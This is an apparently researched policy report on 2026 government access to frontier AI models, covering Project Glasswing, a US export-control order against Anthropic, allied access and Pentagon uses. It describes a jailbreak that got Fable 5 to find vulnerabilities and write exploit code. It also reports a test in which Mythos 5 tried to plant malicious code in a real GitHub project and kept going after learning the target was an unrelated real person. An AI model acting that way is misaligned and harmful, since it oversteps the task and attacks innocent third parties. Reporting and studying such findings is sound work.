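Anthropic attributes these skills to Mythos's general programming and reasoning ability. This makes them hard to remove, because a model must be able to find a program's flaws to repair it well. The company expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, so it set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations repair important software first.

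Anthropic's figures put the number of organisations nearer 50 than 40, with 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 unnamed ones. Its published criterion for the unnamed group was that they "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". This is a sensible way to spread the benefit, since one repair by Microsoft protects everyone who installs the update. It also favours large companies, some of which had commercial ties to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their clouds. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply separately.

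By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

### Which agencies had Mythos

Anthropic named no government bodies among its partners, but Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos, and one of its sources said other parts of the Pentagon were too. It was unclear how the NSA used the model. Most other users scanned their own systems for flaws, but an intelligence agency could also search for flaws in other people's systems.

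The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the Pentagon was using Mythos while it argued in court that Anthropic's products threatened national security. CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, still did not have the model. If Mythos had found a flaw in software that runs water utilities, NSA analysts could have learned of it, while CISA, which warns utilities, would have had to wait for someone to pass it on.

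*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, partly addressed this. It gave the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to help civilian agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, which could include the strongest models "where appropriate". It also directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. However, it did not require any developer to supply CISA or a hospital with a model.

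The NSA received a larger role. Its director decides, with the help of a classified test of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and to choose those partners together with the government. During that time, agencies could have the model to themselves. Partners such as banks or power companies would receive it next. The public would wait longer, and the order sets no limit on how much longer.

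The NSA's interests can therefore conflict, because it judges which models are dangerous enough to hold back and also has an obvious use for models that can break into computers. The order tried to reassure developers by ruling out reading these provisions as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing". Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

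### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers blocked dangerous requests about hacking and biology and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release.

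Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It took effect at once and required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

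The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Two weeks of talks followed. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Dario Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The letter did not mention any change for Fable 5.

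The government thus allowed the version with fewer safeguards to return first. This makes sense if officials worried more about who was using each model than about what it could do, because they could vet a short list of infrastructure companies but not the public.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the license requirement for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the department's notice that "a license is no longer required", even for foreign nationals in the United States. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

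Anthropic had made two kinds of concession. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases but causes more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, agreed that the company's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". It also promised designated agencies early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. According to press reports, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. Even after the controls ended, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, could have Mythos 5.

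### The power that Lutnick used

Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", where someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds given in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

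The firm found little precedent for applying either to Fable 5. Earlier controls had covered a model's weights, and this was apparently the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology. The order also treated use over the internet as an export. When somebody in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server and only the answer crosses the border. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

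The order's scope is the hardest part to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But a rule about the intelligence services of particular countries does not obviously justify requiring a licence for every foreigner. The order also left American criminals free to use Fable 5.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The government lifted the requirement soon afterwards, which probably made the case much less urgent. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were worried about the government's willingness to intervene again.

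### Was the jailbreak serious enough?

Anthropic complied but objected to the standard behind the order. It argued that a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a particular behaviour, should not be enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. Every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour, would be far more serious, but nobody had found one for Fable 5.

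To support this, Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. It also reported that every model it tried, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If this is right, the Amazon report did not show that Fable 5 was giving attackers anything new. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models, so Amazon or CAISI could repeat it.

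The government could answer that the report was a warning about the safeguards. Researchers had got past them within three days of the launch, and a more determined attacker might go further. Anthropic itself thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. A spy service that found one would not announce it, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo an attack. This is a reasonable argument for acting quickly on little evidence, but a weaker one for not telling the company what the evidence was. It also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had its hacking abilities by design and were using them for defence.

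Part of the trouble was that developers and officials had no shared scale for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique shows why such a scale would not settle every dispute. By Anthropic's account, it scored low on capability because weaker models could do the same. But Anthropic also described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which takes almost no effort and is something anybody might try. The proposal does not specify how the four scores combine. If an easy, obvious jailbreak with little effect counted as moderately severe, the government's reaction would look less excessive than it does in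 Anthropic's account.

The two sides were closer on principle. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it uses a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected to a power that nobody had defined in advance.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented on Mythos 5. At the administration's request, it gave the model to a small group of partners instead. Sam Altman called this "bad news" on X, and OpenAI described the limited preview as a "short-term step" in its announcement.

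Accounts differ on how much say officials had over the partners. Wingrove and Metz report that the US government approved them. OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Approval, unlike notification, implies that officials could remove a partner, but it isn't publicly known whether they removed any. The government did influence the timing of the wider release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

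The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the administration now runs a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Its main evidence is that OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its best models, and a company in that position does not need a formal order to understand the risk of refusing. The center opposes this administration, but its reading fits Altman's evident reluctance, and Wingrove and Metz also describe OpenAI as acting under pressure. The center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Like Anthropic, it would let the government restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review.

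### Astra and Argon

The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra appear to have come from OpenAI's own rules. On 1 September the company classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations two days later and said that paying ChatGPT users would get access within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Business Today reported that Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

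Public reports leave it unclear whether government agencies were among the first users of Argon or of Astra's full functions, and whether officials helped choose the first users. Trump's order had asked for a voluntary framework to govern these decisions, and the administration reportedly finished it in early August. The framework could have applied to both releases, but the government has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

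### Who chooses, and by what criteria

A developer that selects its own users and a government that approves them may choose similar lists of banks, software companies and utilities, but they are accountable to different people. A hospital that Anthropic turns away can try another developer, while a government refusal might apply to every developer's strongest model. Voters and courts can in theory correct the government, but only if they know what it decided and why.

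| Model and date | Who chose the restricted users | Public criteria | US agencies among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | Anthropic | Builds or maintains critical software; from June, newcomers must meet security requirements | The NSA, according to unnamed sources |
| Mythos 5, from 26 June | The government approved a set of Anthropic's partners | "Trusted partners" that operate or defend critical infrastructure | Unclear |
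| GPT-5.6 preview, from 26 June | OpenAI, which shared the participants with the government | "Trusted partners", without a definition | Unclear |
| Astra's full cyber functions, from September | OpenAI, as far as is known | Its own testers | Unclear |
| Mythos 5.1, from October | Anthropic, from applications | Qualifying security professionals, in three tiers of access | Unclear |

Anthropic's criteria have become somewhat more open. In September it limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), while anyone could use Fable 5.1. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program and moved existing Glasswing members into the "Specialized Access" tier. Security teams, including those that were not on a list in April, can now apply through the program for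 one of three levels of access.

Trump's order gives the purpose of early access, which is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but no test for who qualifies as a trusted partner. The threshold for a covered model depends on a classified benchmark. A developer can ask the government whether its model is above the threshold, but competitors, customers and journalists can't check the answer. Some secrecy about the benchmark is justified because its tasks could show attackers which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules for choosing partners.

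### No public rule for releasing models

On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, said it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The Commerce Department issued a formal rule on 15 November that concerns hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes controls on remote access to advanced chips and servers, meant to stop foreign users from getting around export restrictions by renting computers in third countries. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The announcement does not address whether letting a foreigner use an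 American company's model is an export, the question Lutnick's letter raised.

Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to recommend how the government should oversee AI. It has 120 days to report, until 1 February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has put more emphasis on how companies report incidents than on how they release models, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

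By December, Congress had not passed a law defining the government's power to decide who may use a model. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democratic representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants to go further and let the government stop the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so such proposals have a better chance in the new Congress, though a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Until a law or a court ruling defines the power, the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one of 12 June, and a developer would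 have no published standard to check its model against beforehand.

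## Which other governments have access, and on what terms?

A foreign government can get one of the strongest American models only if the developer offers it and the US government allows it, and few have met both conditions. The public bodies outside the United States known to have received Mythos are Britain's AI Security Institute, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, India's computer emergency team CERT-In and NATO. In April 2026, only the British institute was known to have it.

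### Britain's testing access

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. In early June, Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* still described the British government as the only known holder of the model outside the United States. Money and staff helped the institute get access. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, it has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By April it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before public launch.

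The institute's results gave ministers a measure of Mythos from a source other than its seller. The model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It struggled against a hardened network with active defenders, and the institute couldn't say whether it would succeed against real, well-defended systems.

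A government can learn how dangerous a model is by testing it, but testing doesn't repair anything. Finding the flaws in a hospital's software requires running the model on that software, and Anthropic's partners have this kind of operational access. Britain may have some too, since the NSA's British counterparts say they also have access to Mythos. It isn't publicly clear whether they use it to scan British networks, attack foreign ones, or only study the test results.

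Testers can also learn things that an ordinary customer would miss and that an agency would want to know before using a model on its own networks. In a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 failed to break into a simulated network and then tried to plant malicious code in a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off at the time. The institute found that the model often continued after learning that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

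The institute depends on developers to volunteer their models. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before the launch on 1 September, although comparable American organisations received the model, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was apparently the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public reason, and British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. One omission doesn't establish a policy, and the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier. But the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex had a point when he said an institute in this position "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent testing compulsory.

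### Europe's wait

European agencies had almost no insight into Mythos in April. POLITICO asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder. The German agency had learned something from those talks about how the model worked, but it could not test the model. Meanwhile, the European Central Bank called in the euro area's banks after learning that Mythos had found flaws in financial software they widely used, The Next Web reported.

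The Decoder blames the lack of a European body that could deal with Anthropic on equal technical terms. The European Commission's AI Office has more than 125 staff, but slow hiring and rigid pay have made it hard to recruit specialists. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, gave a legal explanation. She said Anthropic did not owe regulators what the Act would otherwise require because it had not released Mythos on the European market. If she is right, the Act gives European regulators the least power over the models that developers consider too dangerous to sell. But EU guidelines count some internal use of a model as placing it on the market, so the gap may be narrower than she suggests.

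In late April an unnamed official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* attributes this opposition to the risk of misuse and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the service to federal agencies such as the NSA. Allies were therefore competing with American agencies for computing time as well as seeking permission.

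Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos at the end of May, after lobbying from the EU. The two sides then had to agree on what security the EU would provide and, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, how much access the company would have to European systems while Europeans used the model. In June, Anthropic added organisations from more than 15 countries to its programme. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, named countries such as Australia, France, Japan and India, all friendly to the United States. Most of these organisations ran or supplied critical infrastructure, so a power company in one of the countries could have Mythos while its government did not.

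Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but did not get Mythos 5.1. OpenAI had been more forthcoming, and its models partly filled the gap. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reported that ENISA could also use OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and Astra by then.

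The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* quotes an official who said that CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, was conducting only small, controlled experiments with Mythos because the model runs on third-party servers and a full scan would expose sensitive government data to them. Such a scan would also show a foreign company where India's systems are weakest.

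| Body | Models | Since | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra | Before each model's announcement or release | Access for testing; no Mythos 5.1 before launch |
| ENISA (EU) | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 for Mythos 5 | Defensive use only for Mythos; no Mythos 5.1 |
| CERT-In (India) | Mythos, version unclear | Reported by November 2026 | Small datasets, by its own choice |
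| NATO | Mythos, version unclear | Reported by September 2026 | Unclear |

Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* is the source for both the limit on ENISA and NATO's place in the programme. Amodei has said that Anthropic wants to offer Mythos to governments allied with the United States to defend democracies, and has warned against governments using it on their own citizens. It is unclear how Anthropic would detect such use.

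### China's position

China can use strong AI models without an American company's permission. Its developers publish models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K2.7, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. The White House has also accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A company that does this gets part of the benefit of an American model without an agreement.

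The Chinese armed forces could run any of the downloadable models, including Llama, without the developers' knowledge. Evidence that they do so has to come from documents such as tenders and research papers. A tender that names a model shows that a unit wanted it. A contract award shows that the unit agreed to pay for it, but not that the system works or that soldiers rely on it. A paper by a military academic may describe only an idea. These distinctions matter because American developers and officials cite competition with China as a reason to put AI into U.S. armed forces and intelligence agencies quickly.

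### What the June order did abroad

The American order of 12 June showed other governments that a supplier's government could withdraw a model overnight. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. According to the Telegraph, a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" where critical infrastructure relies on one provider.

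Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early testers kept the older Mythos Preview after the order. The two she named, Cisco and Dragos, are both American. She also wrote that the order had cut off ENISA, but the agency had no active access after the offer in late May and terms were still open, so it probably lost only the offer of access.

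Americans also got Mythos 5 back first. The letter of 26 June cleared more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign institutions' access remained uncertain after the formal controls ended on 30 June, and ENISA waited another ten weeks.

AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argued during the shutdown that Europe was not significantly worse off for the moment, partly because Washington would probably relent. It reasoned that the United States could not keep the order in place for long because it also barred the foreign employees on whom American laboratories depend. This was right about Fable 5, which returned after less than three weeks, but less right about Mythos 5, because Washington could restore Americans' access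 to that model and leave foreigners waiting with little harm to itself.

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic with eight other companies subject to American law. If a European ministry replaces Anthropic with OpenAI or Google, its new supplier is still subject to the US government, so the switch protects the ministry against a company's refusal but not against another order from Washington.

### Building national models

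In June, Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that politicians across Europe had responded by calling for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computers and data under a country's own control. The European Commission had published a plan on 3 June that aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. The Commission has not settled who will pay. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard, and the rest would stay open to all suppliers. Britain has a £500 million fund for its own developers.

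These sums are meant to close a large gap. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power, according to figures Nolan cites from the research firm Epoch AI. Mistral, a French company and the EU's strongest AI developer, was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $23.2 billion. In April, Anthropic was considering offers that valued it at more than $900 billion, nearly forty times as much.

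Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe needs to match frontier models and would rather it built smaller, cheaper ones. There is some evidence for her view even in cybersecurity. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had credited Mythos with discovering. But recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so his result doesn't show that a small model could have found it unaided.

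Governments can also start by moving their most sensitive data to domestic suppliers. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing Palantir's software with that of a French company, ChapsVision, and Germany's has also changed supplier. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to continue this way, using European systems for national security data and American ones for commerce. An agency can accept a somewhat weaker product for sorting files in exchange for control, but a weaker product may not find security flaws before a foreign spy service does.

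### Bargaining for access

The alternative is to make access to American models harder to withdraw. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts, which an export order can override. It also recommends that mid-sized countries invest in the AI capability they can afford and keep paying for basic security, which still prevents many attacks.

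Allies have bargaining power. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea supply machines and parts that American chips depend on, so Washington needs their help to enforce its export controls. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they lead to a shutdown.

Such a guarantee would have two weaknesses. Washington would probably insist on an exception for national security, the reason it gave for the June order. A promise between governments also would not oblige a company to hand over its newest model. As far as is publicly known, no American order barred Anthropic from giving Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, so a useful agreement would have to commit the developers as well. A copy of the weights on an ally's own servers would be harder to take back but would increase the risk of theft.

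The EU is working on both responses. The Commission and ENISA are drafting a blueprint for access to advanced models and planned to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026, which would give a developer fewer reasons to refuse access. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reported that, at a later meeting of the EU's digital ministers, Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, called for an international agreement on controlling AI. Hungary had earlier proposed compulsory independent evaluators inside the leading laboratories. Nearly all of those laboratories are in the United States or China, so Europe would need those governments' consent to place evaluators there.

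## What have these deployments been used for, and how well do they work?

Most of the public evidence on how useful frontier models are to governments comes from the officials who bought them and the companies that sold them. It shows that governments use the models for several purposes, especially office work, but it includes few measurements of how well they perform.

| Use | What is on the record | What is unclear |
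|---|---|---|
| Drafting, research and administration on GenAI.mil | Pentagon officials have described it in detail | Whether the work is as good as staff would produce alone |
| Intelligence and targeting in Palantir's Maven | The Pentagon says Maven used Claude and now uses other models | What the models do there and how often they are wrong |
| Research at Lawrence Livermore | Anthropic announced access for more than 10,000 staff | What the research has achieved |
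| The capture of Nicolás Maduro | An Anthropic executive asked a vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation | Whether it was this operation, as the press reported, and what Claude did |
| The war with Iran | The Pentagon says people, not AI, drew up the target lists | How far those people relied on a model's analysis |

### Office work on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its chatbot platform for unclassified work, on 9 December 2025. A pop-up on staff computers read "I want YOU to use AI", and several people feared that hackers had got into the network, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. The platform offered only Google's Gemini until 31 August 2026, when the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5 (IL5). Staff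 can upload documents and ask a model to search, summarise or rewrite them.

Most of the known uses are mundane. Emil Michael mentioned writing job descriptions and annual reports to Congress, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). He said staff could load the source papers and get a draft report in five hours instead of 200. Army recruiters ask a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star which waiver an applicant needs, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said his team worked with soldiers to build an agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another of the team's tools cut a reporting process for the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

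The use of AI in logistics is less advanced. The Defense Logistics Agency wants to predict shortages before they become urgent, since some weapon parts take two to five years to reach the troops. In October 2026 the agency was still preparing its data, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026).

The reported savings could be real. If staff spent another 50 hours checking Michael's report to Congress, they would still save 145. But neither he nor Hetrick said how long the checking took or how many mistakes the drafts contained, and Michael's round numbers may have been illustrative. Jacob Glassman, another senior Pentagon official, said that a short-staffed team had used the platform for a report to Congress and called the result its best in five years. That team had just finished the report and was under orders to use the new tool, so its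 opinion is weak evidence of how well the tool works.

Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). He compared it to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. His doubt is reasonable for the department as a whole, but a single task is easy to test. The Pentagon could assign the same report to two teams, let only one use the model, and have readers who don't know which team used it count the errors in each report. It can afford this experiment, since it is requesting nearly $30 billion for AI computing in fiscal 2027.

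Using AI for office work also carries a security risk. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave the hypothetical example of an assistant with access to separate files on maintenance, supplies and deployments. If asked which units would struggle over the next 60 days, it could produce an assessment that none of the files contained. That assessment would be more valuable to an enemy than any one file, and a platform cleared only for unclassified work might be the wrong place to store it. Lee sells security products, but the risk he describes follows from the software's purpose, which is to combine information.

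### What a user count shows

GenAI.mil had 1.1 million users by February 2026, 1.3 million by May and 1.5 million by June. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million at the start of July, and Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million out of about three million staff on 1 September. Growth may have stalled over the summer with a little over half the workforce signed up, or the Pentagon may have repeated an old figure.

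The February figure the Pentagon gave DefenseScoop is a count of "unique users," so someone who logged in once in December counts as much as someone who uses the platform all day. Hegseth wrote that he expected "every member of the department" to log in, according to Joint Base San Antonio, so some people presumably did so because they were told to.

Michael went further in June, saying that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". The number of prompts makes this hard to believe. By 22 May users had sent more than 57 million, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 per user in over five months, and fewer than half a million for each of the roughly 118 weekdays in that period. The average weekday therefore had fewer than half a million users, even if each sent only one prompt. Daily use was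 probably above that average by June, but it would have had to triple to fit Michael's claim. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) also inflated the number of users, describing the platform as "used by 3 million" people when roughly that many were allowed to use it.

### What users say

In early reviews, some users praised the platform for memos and presentations, but others doubted that it made the military much more effective, according to Geo News' *GenAI.mil*.

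Officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent in September were still divided. One used AI for everything possible and refused to see staff whose work had not gone through it at least once. Another paid for Claude at home and said that 20 minutes with it produced as much as four hours on government systems. This official complained that they could not build agents with GenAI.mil or use it inside an email inbox, and that it had no API, which would let other software call its models.

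These complaints are mostly about the software around the model. If an official has to copy 30 emails into a chat window one by one, a better model will not save much time. The complaints also show that a government-only deployment can be worse than the public product. The official could get a stronger tool at home by paying for a subscription, but could not lawfully use it for sensitive work.

The complaint about agents is puzzling, because Glassman had said in April that staff had built 100,000 of them in two weeks, and in July a task force was training sailors to build them. Perhaps some offices had the feature and others did not. Or the official may have meant agents that can act in other programs, whereas many of the 100,000 could be chatbots with saved instructions. Glassman did not say how many were still in use.

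Anthropic publishes somewhat better figures for its civilian government customers. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reported that weekly active users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February 2026. A weekly count at least excludes people who tried the product once and left. In a four-week trial with 34 software developers in Utah's state agencies, 71% (about 24 people) said they had saved at least 20 hours. These are the developers' own estimates, and nobody independent has checked them.

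### Targeting and intelligence in Maven

Project Maven began as a Pentagon effort to find possible targets in drone images and video. Palantir's Maven Smart System now also includes language models, which can summarise reports and answer questions about them. Image software might label a bus as a missile launcher, whereas a language model might leave out of its summary that a launcher has moved.

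Michael said in September that Palantir's Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic, so he had a reason to praise the replacements. The users were probably also comparing new models with an older Claude, since the Pentagon had stopped taking Anthropic's products in March. He did not say which model was most accurate.

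DefenseScoop wrote that the US military had reportedly used AI extensively in the war with Iran. Michael said in June that a specialised group was still drawing up target lists "independent of AI". He said AI could help decide when to strike a target that people had chosen, based on the weather and the positions of American and allied forces, which would use fewer resources and reduce the risk of hitting friendly troops. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of how people respond to advice from algorithms, describes the US as using such systems in Iran to get targeting information to commanders faster.

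Both accounts could be true, because a person can choose a target while relying on a model for the facts. For example, a model might condense 40 reports about a warehouse and omit the one that says displaced families have moved in. If an officer reads the summary and adds the warehouse to the target list, the officer made the decision, but the model's omission caused the mistake. The timing of a strike also matters, because it partly determines who will be nearby.

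Michael did not say how often the models in Maven make errors, how often officers reject their suggestions, or whether strikes planned with them harm more or fewer civilians than strikes planned without them. To find out whether a model contributed to a mistaken strike, an investigator would need its answer, the documents behind it and a record of what the officer read, which may not survive if the system deletes its history. It is also uncertain how much officers would question the model's answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares future army officers with civilians on a target-identification task, and notes that there is little behavioural research in military settings on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily.

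Even less is public about Claude's reported part in the Maduro operation. Planning a raid involves many tasks, from translating intercepted messages to choosing a route, so the operation's success is weak evidence of how well Claude did any of them.

### Research at Lawrence Livermore

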